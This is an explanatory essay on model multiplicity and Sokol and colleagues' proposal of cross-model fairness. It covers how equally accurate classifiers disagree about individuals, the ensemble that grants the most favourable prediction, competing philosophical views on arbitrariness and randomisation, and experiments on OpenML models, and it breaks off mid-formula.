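# Kacper Sokol on model multiplicity and cross-model fairness

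## How equally accurate models come to disagree, and what cross-model fairness requires

Cross-model fairness requires that when several predictive models are equally accurate, each person gets the same automated decision from all of them. Sokol, Kull and colleagues proposed it in *Cross-model Fairness* (2022) for settings such as credit and parole, where everyone prefers one outcome to the other. Most research on algorithmic fairness takes a model as given and examines how it treats groups or two similar people. Sokol and colleagues examined the earlier step of choosing the model.

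Two equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) fitted models that predict re-arrest, using records of American defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. Their most accurate linear model (one that adds up weighted points for age, sex, earlier convictions and so on) predicted that one defendant would be arrested again, while a second linear model predicted that he or she would not. Both models had an error rate of 32.7% on the data used to fit them and 33.4% on fresh data, and they made the same prediction for nearly everyone else. But being 25 or younger added half a point to the score in the first model and more than ten points in the second. If a parole board relied on such predictions, this person's release could depend on which model the developer kept, and the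 developer could not use the error rates to choose between them.

Both models are classifiers, which use a description of a case to assign it one of a fixed set of labels, here two. Accuracy is the share of labelled cases for which the model returns the true label. Because accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, practitioners also use a confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by true and predicted class. Suppose parole is the favourable prediction and the people who ought to get it are those who would not reoffend. The table's four cells then show how many people were rightly granted parole, rightly refused it, wrongly granted it and wrongly refused it. Recall is the share of those who ought to get parole who are granted it, and specificity is the share of the others who are refused. A model that grants everybody parole has 100% recall and 0% specificity.

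### Why training yields many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman named this phenomenon the "Rashomon effect", which is still its usual name, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to the same crime report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman used the term for the existence of many different equations with about the same minimum error. His simplest example is a regression limited to five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations generally come within 1% of the best one's error. The same happens with more flexible methods. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions, and when Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data and regrew one, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He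 also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions of about equal error.

Breiman worried about explanation, since each equation gives a different picture of which variables matter. But models that work differently can still make the same decisions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 models with nearly equal performance from Catalan prison records. The weights varied considerably across models, yet nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78, and the disagreements clustered around people close to the line between the two labels. Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that perform equally well on a task but differ in their workings or predictions. Predictive multiplicity is the narrower case in which equally accurate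 models give the same person different predictions. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind with equal or nearly equal performance.

Equally accurate models can disagree because some information is missing from the data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) describes two losses. Any description of the world as data simplifies it and leaves some of what happens to chance, and the developer then sees only a finite sample of cases. Better data can reduce only the second loss. When the data cannot settle which model is right, the developer's choices determine which one is produced. A developer may choose a simple model so that people can understand it, or use popular settings out of habit. The choice of random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, is arbitrary, yet a different seed can produce a different model.

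Developers usually choose among models by accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model multiplicity* that this overlooks potentially important differences between equally accurate models, for instance in fairness or interpretability. They also see multiplicity as an opportunity, because a developer can pursue such aims without giving up accuracy.

### Counting the people affected

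Marx and colleagues wanted developers to report multiplicity as routinely as they report test error, and they devised two measures for it. Both start from a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would ordinarily deploy, and from a set S of competing models whose error exceeds the baseline's by no more than a chosen tolerance. Ambiguity is the share of people who get a conflicting prediction from at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that can change when a single competitor replaces the baseline. For n people, with the maximum running over all models h in S:

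ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 if the two models differ on person i and 0 if they agree. The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. Ambiguity can use a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy uses the single competing model that changes the most predictions. Ambiguity is therefore always at least as large as discrepancy.

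In a toy example from the same paper, 100 people are split into four groups of 25, and each of four linear classifiers gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, and no linear classifier does better. Any two of them disagree on 50 people (the two groups that one or the other gets wrong), so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model.

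Accuracy limits how large discrepancy can get. With two labels, two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong about it, so the share of people they disagree on cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of people. Re-arrest is much harder to predict. On the ProPublica data, which Marx and colleagues balanced so that each outcome made up half the cases, the best linear model was still wrong about roughly one person in three, so an equally accurate competitor could reverse up to two thirds of its predictions.

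The actual figures were lower, though still large. With a tolerance of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found a competitor that reversed 17% of the baseline's predictions, and 44% of people had their prediction reversed by at least one competitor. Across eight data sets on re-arrest and failure to appear in court, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. It could also differ between ethnic groups. In the data on violent re-arrest, 72.9% of African-American defendants received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. Ranking the competitors on the ProPublica data by how evenly their accuracy was spread across ethnic groups did not settle which model to use, because 102 models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion.

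Estimates of multiplicity depend heavily on how one searches for competing models. The figures of 17% and 44% come from integer programming, an optimisation method that can search all linear models for the competitor that disagrees most. When the researchers compared 1,100 models trained with an off-the-shelf package, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Comparing models that have already been trained can reveal multiplicity, but it tends to understate it and cannot rule it out.

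Work on the subject has grown quickly since. Ganesh and colleagues found 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme, 35% of them on predictive multiplicity. Other researchers study conflicting explanations, or models that are equally accurate overall but differ in how fairly they treat groups. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), which extends the question to forecasting, also lists research on multiplicity that arises from the data set itself and newer work on the root causes of multiplicity.

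### Sokol and colleagues' definitions

Kacper Sokol works mainly on explaining the outputs of predictive models. He wrote the paper with Meelis Kull of the University of Tartu, Jeffrey Chan of RMIT University and Flora Salim of the University of New South Wales. Chan and Salim belonged to ADM+S, the Australian Research Council's centre of excellence for automated decision-making and society. Sokol was a research fellow there before he moved to ETH Zurich and later to the People-Centered Computing Lab at the Università della Svizzera italiana. Sokol and his colleagues posted the first version on 14 March 2022 under the title *Ethical and Fairness Implications of Model Multiplicity*. The fourth version, from July 2024, has the present title, and the paper appeared in the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*.

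Marx and colleagues had already raised the idea of giving the favourable prediction to people who receive conflicting ones. They listed it as one option, alongside thinking harder about which model to deploy and deploying none, and said that they "do not advocate a general prescription". Sokol and colleagues made the idea a named, formally stated fairness requirement and supported it with a moral argument that draws on the presumption of innocence. They also extended it from linear models to any kind of classifier and any measure of performance. For evidence, they used models that other people had trained and shared in a public repository, whereas Marx and colleagues had constructed competing models to study multiplicity. Using shared models is more realistic, but it does not allow the exact counts that integer programming gives.

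The definitions start from a model family F, the set of all models that one learning method, with its stated restrictions, can produce from a fixed data set. A measure m, such as accuracy, scores each model on a performance validation set of cases with known labels. The label 1 is the favourable outcome and 0 is the unfavourable one.

**Strict multiplicity.** The models in the family that reach exactly the same performance ε form a performance band:

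F_ε = { f ∈ F : m(f) = ε }

A strict band contains only models with the same accuracy, whereas the set that Marx and colleagues used contains every model up to a certain error, including the best ones. Under the strict definition, someone whom a 98% accurate model rejects has no grounds for complaint if a 99% accurate model would have accepted them, because the two models belong to different bands.

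**Disputable region.** This is the part of the space X of possible cases on which at least two models in the band disagree:

{ x ∈ X : f(x) ≠ f′(x) for some f, f′ ∈ F_ε }

The disputable region covers people whom nobody has yet assessed. Sokol and colleagues illustrate it with three models, each a straight line that separates two groups of points perfectly. The models disagree about anyone who later falls between the lines. A developer can look for such people by comparing the models' decisions person by person on a fairness validation set. The set needs no labels, because the developer compares the models with each other rather than with the truth. If nobody in the set lies in the disputable region, the developer will find no disagreement.

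**Cross-model fairness.** A model f in the band is fair towards a group of people A if every other model in the band treats each of them as f does:

f(x) = f′(x) for every f′ ∈ F_ε and every x ∈ A

**Fair-by-design ensemble.** An ensemble is a model that combines the outputs of several others, usually by majority vote. This one takes the most favourable output:

f⋆(x) = max f(x), with the maximum over all f ∈ F_ε

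f⋆ returns the favourable label, 1, if at least one model does, however many return 0. It may not belong to the same family as the models it combines. For example, if two models have straight decision boundaries that cross, the boundary of f⋆ has a corner, so no single straight line can reproduce it.

**Relaxed multiplicity** requires a model's performance to match ε only to within a tolerance δ. On 100 labelled cases, accuracy changes in steps of one percentage point, so many models have the same accuracy. On 5,000 cases the steps are 0.02 points, and one extra mistake puts a model in a different band. Strict bands on large data sets can therefore be nearly empty for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Rounding accuracy to two or three decimal places, as Sokol and colleagues did in some of their experiments, groups such models together again. It also brings more disagreement into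 each band, so how much unfairness can be found depends partly on δ, and no value of δ is obviously right.

Ganesh and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all five definitions. They argue that much formal work on multiplicity fixes one class of models and one prepared data set, and so leaves out the choices developers make while collecting and cleaning the data. Two banks that prepared the same loan records differently could build equally accurate models that disagree about an applicant, but a family of models defined on a single data set would not include both.

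### Same scores, different people

Even a finer measure than accuracy can fail to separate the models in a band. Sokol and colleagues give an example of 100 cases and several models that make two errors each, so all of them are 98% accurate. A confusion matrix shows whether a model's errors are two wrongful refusals, two wrongful acceptances or one of each. But two of the models have identical confusion matrices and still err on different people. For example, models A and B could each wrongly refuse one person and wrongly accept another, affecting four different people in all, and agree on the other 96.

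| Person | Ought to get | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | acceptance | refuses (error) | accepts |
| Q | acceptance | accepts | refuses (error) |
| R | refusal | accepts (error) | refuses |
| S | refusal | refuses | accepts (error) |

Models A and B have the same confusion matrix, and therefore the same recall, specificity and any other score calculated from it. Yet for P and Q, the choice of model determines whether each is correctly accepted or wrongly refused. Neither the matrix nor these scores can show this, because the matrix counts a model's errors without recording which people they affect.

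Cross-model fairness is a property of the whole band, although its definition reads like a test of a single model. If A matches every other model in its band on everyone in the group, then all of those models match one another and all pass. If any two models differ about one person, every model in the band fails, because each must conflict with at least one of the two. A developer therefore cannot meet the requirement by choosing between A and B, and must instead change the band by restricting the model family, measuring performance differently or reaching a level of accuracy that fewer models attain. The result depends even on models that nobody has trained. Sokol and colleagues explicitly accept this, counting other models in the band "regardless of whether the model-maker is aware of their existence".

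The term "cross-model fairness" is also ambiguous. In the paper's highlights, it guarantees that a person receives the same prediction from all the equivalent models. In the introduction, it guarantees each person the most favourable outcome available from the family. The two guarantees coincide when the models in a band agree about everyone, since each person then has only one available outcome. Otherwise they differ. Suppose the developer adds a restriction that rules out model B, leaving only A in the band. Agreement is now complete and the formal definition holds, but P, who deserved acceptance and would have got it from B, is refused. The ensemble f⋆ accepts P, Q, R and S, possibly with lower accuracy, but A and B still disagree about all four.

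The two demands also conflict. Removing models from a band can only reduce disagreement, but it can also only shrink the set of people whom f⋆ accepts. Adding models has the opposite effects. Sokol and colleagues recommend restricting the family where possible and using f⋆ where too many alternatives remain. These remedies are very different for someone in P's position, because the first may remove the only model that would have accepted them.

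## Whether a person is wronged when an equally accurate model would have favoured them

In the table above, model A refuses P, whom the equally accurate model B would accept. The table shows that P deserved acceptance, but a bank or parole board doesn't have that information. It can see only that its models disagree about P, and they disagree in the same way about S, who should be refused. S can therefore make any complaint that P bases on model multiplicity. The moral question is whether disagreement between equally accurate models gives people a claim regardless of what they turn out to deserve.

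### The claim to the most favourable outcome

Sokol and colleagues think a person is wronged when a model rejects them and an equally accurate one would have accepted them. Suppose a bank chose model A for its accuracy, and A rejects an applicant whom the equally accurate model B would accept. Accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either model, and if it picked A ad hoc, it has no other reason for its choice. The applicant can then ask for B, but something has to break the tie in their favour. For that, Sokol and colleagues turn to criminal law. They cite the presumption of innocence and the ratio of the English jurist William Blackstone: "It is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffers." On their view, if the evidence is unconvincing or the vote is not unanimous, the person should get the most favourable treatment. The equally accurate models can be seen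 as competing reasonable readings of the same evidence, so that a refusal stands only if every reading supports it.

Sokol and colleagues also argue that people subject to automated decisions are "relatively powerless" next to the organisations that collect the data and build the models, so the model's maker should carry the burden of reaching a decision that nobody can dispute on technical grounds. They accept that the effort may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high, and that many choices of model benefit some people at the expense of others.

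In *Model multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite an argument by the legal scholar Pauline Kim that weakens P's claim. Kim was writing about employers who change a hiring model to reduce its unequal effect on protected groups. She argues that a candidate who would have got the job under the old model has no baseline from which to claim a loss, because nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. By the same reasoning, P is not entitled to B merely because it exists. But unlike Kim's employer, P's bank has no reason for its choice, and Kim's argument leaves open whether it owes P one.

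### Why an arbitrary refusal may wrong nobody

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a private lender or employer does not owe applicants a non-arbitrary decision. They consider several things people might mean by "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, applicants are wronged only if they relied on criteria the lender had announced, and the wrong is then the broken promise. If it means unconstrained by rules, it does not describe an algorithm, which is a set of rules. The most plausible remaining meaning is unreasonable, which depends on whose interests the decision should serve. A lender with a duty to serve the public or the borrower would do wrong by neglecting that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary would add nothing to that criticism. So an arbitrary decision must be one that fails to serve the lender's own ends.

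A single mistaken refusal does not show that the lender should have used a different screening tool, because every tool makes mistakes. The borrower would have to show that, on the available evidence, another tool would serve the lender better over the whole run of cases. Even then, the borrower would be claiming that the lender has a duty to "do what seems reasonably likely to be good for you", and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. They give a similar answer to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Applicants are alike only relative to the purpose of the selection, so a tool that separates two equally good risks only serves that purpose less well than it could.

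This weakens P's claim to have been wronged, since P cannot even point to a better model. B is only as good as A. On Creel and Hellman's analysis, picking one of several equally good best models is not arbitrary in the relevant sense, although the lender has no self-interested reason to pick that one over the others.

Still, they grant that people should take account of the interests of those they affect. P can therefore argue that if A and B serve the bank equally well, P's interest should decide between them. But A accepts Q and B refuses Q, so switching to B would help P and harm Q, and neither has the better case. The fair-by-design ensemble, which accepts anyone whom at least one model accepts, helps P without harming Q. It also wrongly accepts both R and S, whereas A or B alone would wrongly accept only one of them, so the bank would make more bad loans.

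Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in systemic exclusion. A hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces does limited harm, because the others can apply elsewhere. If the same flawed tool screens candidates for every employer, the people it wrongly rejects have no other employer to turn to. Separate tools can have the same effect if their developers train them on the same data. Shutting someone out of a whole sector needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves the companies' aims may not justify exclusion on that scale. How serious the wrong is depends on how much of the sector the rule covers and how important the opportunity is.

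Their remedy is to draw a model at random from the good ones for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model shortlists nine of the ten and misses Juan, another shortlists nine and misses Alice, and each is right about 999 people. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If ten employers each pick one of the two at random, the chance that all ten miss him is one in 1,024. The fair-by-design ensemble would do even better in this example, since it would shortlist all ten qualified people and nobody else. Randomising becomes attractive when the employer has only nine places, or when the models also shortlist unqualified people.

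### Replacing accuracy as a justification

Black and colleagues agree with Sokol and colleagues that decision-makers owe people a justification, but they do not require it to end in a favourable outcome. Accuracy used to seem a sufficient reason for choosing a model because people assumed that only one model could be the most accurate. When several models are equally accurate, the choice between them needs another justification. Black and colleagues call the choice arbitrary if the developer makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing that there was a choice. If the developer deliberately leaves it to chance, they call it random, and it can be justified.

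They propose that developers write down a "meta-rule", a set of criteria beyond accuracy that any acceptable model must meet, with the reasons for each. A lending model, for example, might have to be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates (the recall defined earlier) across demographic groups. The developer should also record the limits on money, staff and data that shaped the search, so that outsiders can judge whether it was thorough enough. Usually several models will still qualify. Black and colleagues describe three ways to reach decisions using these models, and the table applies each to an applicant whom three of ten acceptable models favour.

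| Technique | Result for this applicant | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mode aggregation: follow the majority of models | Refusal every time | A central authority, such as a government, that must be consistent |
| Randomised prediction: draw a model afresh for each decision | A 30% chance of acceptance at each application | Frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show |
| Random model selection: draw one model and use it for everyone | A 30% chance that the firm drew a favourable model, then the same answer each time | Private firms that decide independently, as in hiring and lending |

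The fair-by-design ensemble would accept this applicant every time. The choice of technique also matters across a sector. If five lenders all follow the majority of the same ten models, all five refuse. If each draws its own model independently, the applicant has an 83% chance of being accepted by at least one. Creel and Hellman prefer a fresh draw for each decision, even in lending. This gives the same odds on a first application, and a new chance to anyone who reapplies to the same lender.

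Sokol and colleagues move towards this position in the journal version of their paper. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists the paper's highlights in its entry for their code, *crossmodelfairness*. In the last highlight, they recommend restricting the range of models, as they did in the preprint, and add a "justified prediction aggregation strategy". A justified majority vote would seem to qualify, and the applicant in the table would be refused under it.

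### Parole

Parole is a more favourable case for Sokol and colleagues, because releasing one prisoner need not keep another inside and the decision-maker is the state. Creel and Hellman exempt criminal justice from their argument because the interests involved create duties of accuracy. A prisoner also can't apply to a rival parole board, so one refusal already excludes them from the whole sector. But models A and B fulfil a duty of accuracy equally well, so the exemption does not secure P's release. Black and colleagues' advice for governments points to a majority vote among models, which might not release P either.

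The presumption of innocence fits parole less well than it first appears. It protects unconvicted people who may have committed a past offence, whereas a parole board is trying to predict whether someone already convicted will commit a future one. Keeping someone in prison for an offence they have not committed is uncomfortable, which may be a reason to lean towards release, but the victims of those who do reoffend would bear the harm.

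Blackstone's ratio also supports weighting errors differently, rather than using the ensemble. If it means that one wrongful punishment is as bad as ten wrongful escapes, the favourable outcome is right whenever the chance of innocence exceeds one in eleven. A parole board could build such a weighting into a single model by counting wrongful refusals ten times as heavily as wrongful releases. The ensemble has no such weighting, so a board using it would release a prisoner whenever one model gave a favourable result, however many others gave an unfavourable one.

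Sokol and colleagues raise this worry themselves by imagining the models as a jury with an overwhelming majority against the applicant. They write that one favourable model could still set a precedent, but that the proportion of models on each side and the reasons for their outputs may provide important insights. They do not say what proportion would be enough.

The comparison with a jury suggests that one favourable model should not be enough to decide a case in the applicant's favour. Where the law requires a unanimous verdict, a lone juror can block a conviction but cannot secure an acquittal, and the prosecution can usually try again. The court also fixes the number of jurors in advance, whereas anyone with the data can keep training models until one favours the applicant. Models that are equally accurate across a population may not be equally credible about each person in it, since a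 model may do well on most cases and badly on cases like this one. Even if votes were treated as probabilities, one vote in twelve, or about 8%, would fall just short of the one in eleven needed to justify release under Blackstone's ratio. Votes are not probabilities, because models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. A lone favourable model is better treated as a reason to have a person look at the case again, which Sokol and colleagues also suggest as an option.

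Singh and Castillo add that knowing where the models disagree can help in choosing a remedy. If most disputed cases are close to the dividing line, as in their Catalan data, a board could send those cases to human reviewers.

### A fixed number of loans

Suppose that a bank can make 100 loans and that 130 applicants would each be accepted by at least one of the equally accurate models. The bank must refuse at least 30 of them, so it cannot use the ensemble, which would accept all 130. P may still have some claim to a loan, but not one that the bank must always satisfy.

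Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome's distinction between rights and claims. A right alone settles what must be done for its holder. A claim is a weaker reason, grounded in fairness, for a person to receive a good because of desert, need or merit, and others may have claims to the same good. Broome holds that stronger claims should bring a better chance of the good, but should not completely override weaker ones. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim meets both conditions. If three people compete for one loan and their claims have strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. Picking the top score would give the last two no chance, although their claims are each more than half as strong as the first.

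P would then get a chance of a loan but no guarantee. That is less than Sokol and colleagues ask for, but more than *The Algorithmic Leviathan* offers someone refused by a single lender. Creel co-wrote that paper and the later one by Jain and colleagues, which accepts that a single allocation can be unfair because it overrides people's claims. This is a different complaint from arbitrariness. The lottery also requires somebody to decide what gives a person a claim to credit and how to measure it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but reply that every other method of allocation faces it too.

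Blackstone's ratio applies poorly to credit, because a refused loan is a setback rather than a punishment. Getting the loan can also hurt the borrower, since, as Creel and Hellman note, a borrower who defaults may ruin their credit. For the lender, wrongly granting a loan may even cost more than wrongly refusing one. If it earns £1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses £10,000 on a default, it needs ten chances in eleven of repayment just to break even. There may be good reasons to make lenders more generous than that, such as the borrower's need or the lender's market power, but they would apply to people whom all the models refuse as well as to people in the disputable region.

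### Disagreement as injury and as safeguard

Ganesh and colleagues name two main concerns that multiplicity raises for individuals: arbitrary model selection and the homogenisation of outcomes, where the same people lose out everywhere. Reducing one can make the other worse. Sokol and colleagues hold that disagreement between equally accurate models makes a refusal unfair, while Creel and Hellman see disagreement between lenders as giving an applicant refused by one a chance of getting a loan from another.

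Differences between credit scores can support both views. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who discuss a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. Citron and Pasquale see this as evidence of arbitrary assessment. But a consumer with a low score at one bureau may get a loan from a lender that uses another. Black and colleagues recognise this benefit but reject the view that arbitrariness matters only when people have no alternative. They point out that American credit laws seem designed to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the borrower can go elsewhere.

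Cross-model fairness faces its biggest problem when the models all agree. If every model in the performance band refuses someone a loan, the requirement is met, but the person can't borrow at all if every lender uses one of those models. Jain and Creel (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, use a healthcare case study to argue that this can happen to qualified people, because structural biases lead all the equally good models to rate some of them as risky. These people may have the most serious complaint of anyone, but they can't base it on a model that would have favoured them.

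Sokol and colleagues' preferred remedy is to restrict the model family, but if many lenders adopted the same restrictions, more people could be rejected by every lender. The ensemble would not have this effect, because every lender using it would accept anyone favoured by at least one of the equally accurate models. However, it works only where decision-makers have the resources to approve everyone it accepts.

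### What members of the public prefer

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed people whom such decisions might affect. They analysed responses from 358 crowdworkers in the United States and presented the study at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction. Each respondent read about one of eight uses of a model: access to a preventive care plan, job probation, tumour detection, tax audits, airline seat upgrades, rebooking from overfull flights, early access to an app, or the removal of fake reviews. Respondents rated the system before and after learning that a second, equally good model disagreed with it in some cases, and then chose between pairs of remedies.

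Learning about the second model did not significantly change the overall ratings. Respondents became slightly less confident that the system would make good and fair decisions, but slightly more likely to think its use was appropriate. UC San Diego's *When the Stakes Are High, Do Machine Learning Models Make Fair Decisions?* (2025), a university news item about the study, opens with the claim that new research finds machine learning models unfair, which is much stronger than these results support.

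Respondents had much stronger views on the remedies. When deferring to a human expert was one of the two options, they chose it 80% of the time. They preferred training a more complex model in about 61% of its comparisons, defaulting to the desirable outcome in about 58%, keeping the original model in 42%, and choosing at random in only 28%. When asked for their own ideas before they saw the list, 244 of the 358 mentioned a human decision-maker and 21 mentioned the desirable outcome.

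These figures moderately support Sokol and colleagues' remedy, but only where it is easy to grant. Meyer and colleagues left out the desirable default in scenarios where it was unrealistic, such as seat upgrades, because a plane has a fixed number of first-class seats. The dislike of random choice counts somewhat against Creel and Hellman, though respondents judged one system at a time and had little reason to think about exclusion across a sector. The preference for human experts may also be hard to satisfy. If models disagree about a large share of cases, sending all of those cases to people removes much of the saving from automation.

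A bank or public agency can use a survey like this to learn which procedures people are likely to accept, and the results give anyone who ignores multiplicity more reason to explain why. The survey cannot settle whether P has a claim, because people can be wrong about what fairness requires. It also did not establish why respondents chose as they did. They were judging hypothetical systems, and nobody told them that their own result depended on which model the developer had picked. Meyer and colleagues expect that people in that position would rate the system as less fair.

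## How often equally accurate models disagree, and what it costs to favour everyone

Marx and colleagues found large disagreements between equally accurate models, but they had searched for linear models that disagreed as much as possible. Sokol and colleagues measured how much equally accurate models disagree when they are not selected for disagreement. They also measured how much accuracy a decision-maker loses by using the fair-by-design ensemble, which accepts anyone whom at least one model in the band accepts.

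### Models from a public repository

The models came from OpenML, a repository where people share machine learning experiments. Sokol and colleagues picked three data sets that are popular in fairness research, found the best-performing method on the site for each one, and collected the existing runs of that method. All three methods combine many decision trees. A random forest trains trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote, while gradient boosting and AdaBoost add trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes.

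| Data set | Method | Runs | Cases in a test set | Distinct levels of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | Gradient boosting | 442 | 69 | 12 |
| German Credit | Random forest | 102,306 | 100 | 26 |
| Adult | AdaBoost | 411 | 4,885 | 185 |

The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. This is a proxy for a decision, since the dataset doesn't record any actual decisions.

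Each run used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and trains ten models, each on nine parts and tested on the tenth, with a different test part each time. Sokol and colleagues compared models tested on the same part, and used that part both to measure accuracy and to look for people on whom the models disagreed.

Sokol and colleagues preferred shared models because developers ordinarily produce a similar collection while refining a model. But they could not control how the models differed. Each data set also came with its own method, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. They suspect that AdaBoost's flexibility explains the disagreement on Adult, but say that confirming this would take further analysis.

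### How much the models disagreed

One of the two charts Sokol and colleagues designed, the stability profile, shows how many different sets of predictions the models in each performance band make. On Credit Approval, 36 models were 93% accurate but made 12 different sets of predictions for the 69 people. The models in the most accurate band all made the same predictions, as did those in the top band on German Credit. On Adult, no two of the 25 most accurate models made the same set of predictions.

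A fairness profile shows which people the disagreement affects. Each row is a model, each column is a person, and the shading shows the prediction. On Adult, the 25 best models disagreed about 586 of the 4,885 people (12%). Those models spanned 16 strict bands, though, so the figure probably includes disagreements between models with slightly different accuracy, which the strict definition does not count.

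Ambiguity rose sharply below the top band and peaked at between 40% and 90%. Discrepancy varied widely. Many pairs of equally accurate models made identical predictions, while others differed on a substantial share of people. On Adult, ambiguity also depended on the width of the bands, ranging from 0 to 25% in strict bands, 0 to 35% when Sokol and colleagues rounded accuracy to three decimal places, and 0 to 50% when they rounded it to two.

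### Why the highest figures are hard to interpret

The peaks were in weaker bands, and a developer who had a better model would rarely deploy a model from those bands, though Sokol and colleagues point out that a developer may not know a better model exists. Weaker models can also disagree more often, because the sum of two models' error rates limits how often they can differ. Sokol and colleagues also found that ambiguity could stay near its peak across many bands, so someone who gradually improves a weak model may see no gain in consistency until its accuracy passes some threshold.

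The number of runs also affects the figures. Ambiguity cannot fall as models are added, and a band with a single run always has an ambiguity of zero. German Credit had nearly 4,000 runs per band on average, while Adult had about two per strict band. Rounding to two decimal places merged Adult's 185 bands into nine, with about 46 runs in each. Part of the rise from 25% to 50% therefore comes from having more models to compare.

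This may matter mainly for bands with very few models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that estimates of ambiguity on employment data stabilised early as models were added, and that a small collection came close to the result from roughly two million models. But the small collections worked because their models varied in both data and settings, whereas the OpenML runs for each data set all used the same data.

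Models in a band may also differ in accuracy on the wider population, even if they have the same score. A model that makes five mistakes on 69 people is 93% accurate, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and each person accounts for only 1.4 points. Testing two models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, because only the people they disagree about affect the difference in accuracy. Still, if they disagree about four of the 69, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points.

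Adult has the opposite problem. One person's prediction changes accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, while the standard error for a model that is 85% accurate would be about half a point. Strict bands therefore separate models whose accuracies are too close to distinguish on this test set, which is a reason to prefer the rounded bands for Adult, even though they contain more disagreement.

### What the ensemble costs

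When Sokol and colleagues built the fair-by-design ensemble for each band, accuracy fell in almost every case, by up to 15%. The exception was German Credit, where the ensemble improved on models that were less than 70% accurate.

Their Proposition 1 explains part of this. It states that the ensemble's recall is at least as high as that of any model in the band, and its specificity is no higher. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants deserve a loan, and two models each wrongly favour two of the other 50, with one applicant in common. The ensemble favours all three, so specificity falls from 96% to 94%. Each model also wrongly refuses two deserving applicants, again with one in common. The ensemble refuses only that one, so recall rises from 96% to 98%.

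Accuracy stays at 96% in this example, because the ensemble accepts one more deserving applicant and one more undeserving applicant than either model does. In general, when the ensemble replaces one of its models:

change in accuracy = (D − U) / n

Here D and U are the numbers of deserving and undeserving people whom the model refuses but the ensemble accepts, and n is the total number of cases. The ensemble is less accurate than the model only if most of these people are undeserving.

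This explains the result on German Credit, where 70% of people belong to the favourable class. As the ensemble favours more people, it moves towards accepting everyone, which would be 70% accurate, better than a model with 65% accuracy but worse than one with 75%. On Adult, only 24% belong to the favourable class, so accepting everyone would be 24% accurate. The loss could therefore exceed 15% with more models, since they could only add to the people accepted, and most of those added on Adult would be undeserving.

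Proposition 2 covers the extreme case, in which a band contains, for every person, some model that favours them. The ensemble then accepts everybody, with 100% recall and 0% specificity. A flexible enough family of models will produce such a band. If a model correctly refuses an applicant, a flexible method can produce a second model that wrongly accepts them but corrects an existing mistake elsewhere. The two changes cancel out, so the second model has the same accuracy and is in the same band. If the applicant is not in the performance validation set, no correction is needed, because changing their prediction does not affect measured accuracy.

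Sokol and colleagues illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of the most similar training case. Altering the training data can change one person's prediction without affecting anyone else's. The example does not fit their definition of a model family, which keeps the training data fixed, but they note that the many parameters of deep neural networks allow the same kind of change.

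Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, counted any assignment of yes or no to the people in a data set as a model, and kept every model whose expected accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a model drawn at random from this set reversed 12% of the best model's predictions on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on a health data set. Yet for each person, at least one model in the set reverses the best model's prediction, so the ensemble would accept everyone.

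The average is so much lower because most models in the set leave confident predictions alone. For a large data set, the chance that a randomly drawn model reverses a person's prediction is:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(C · |2p − 1|))

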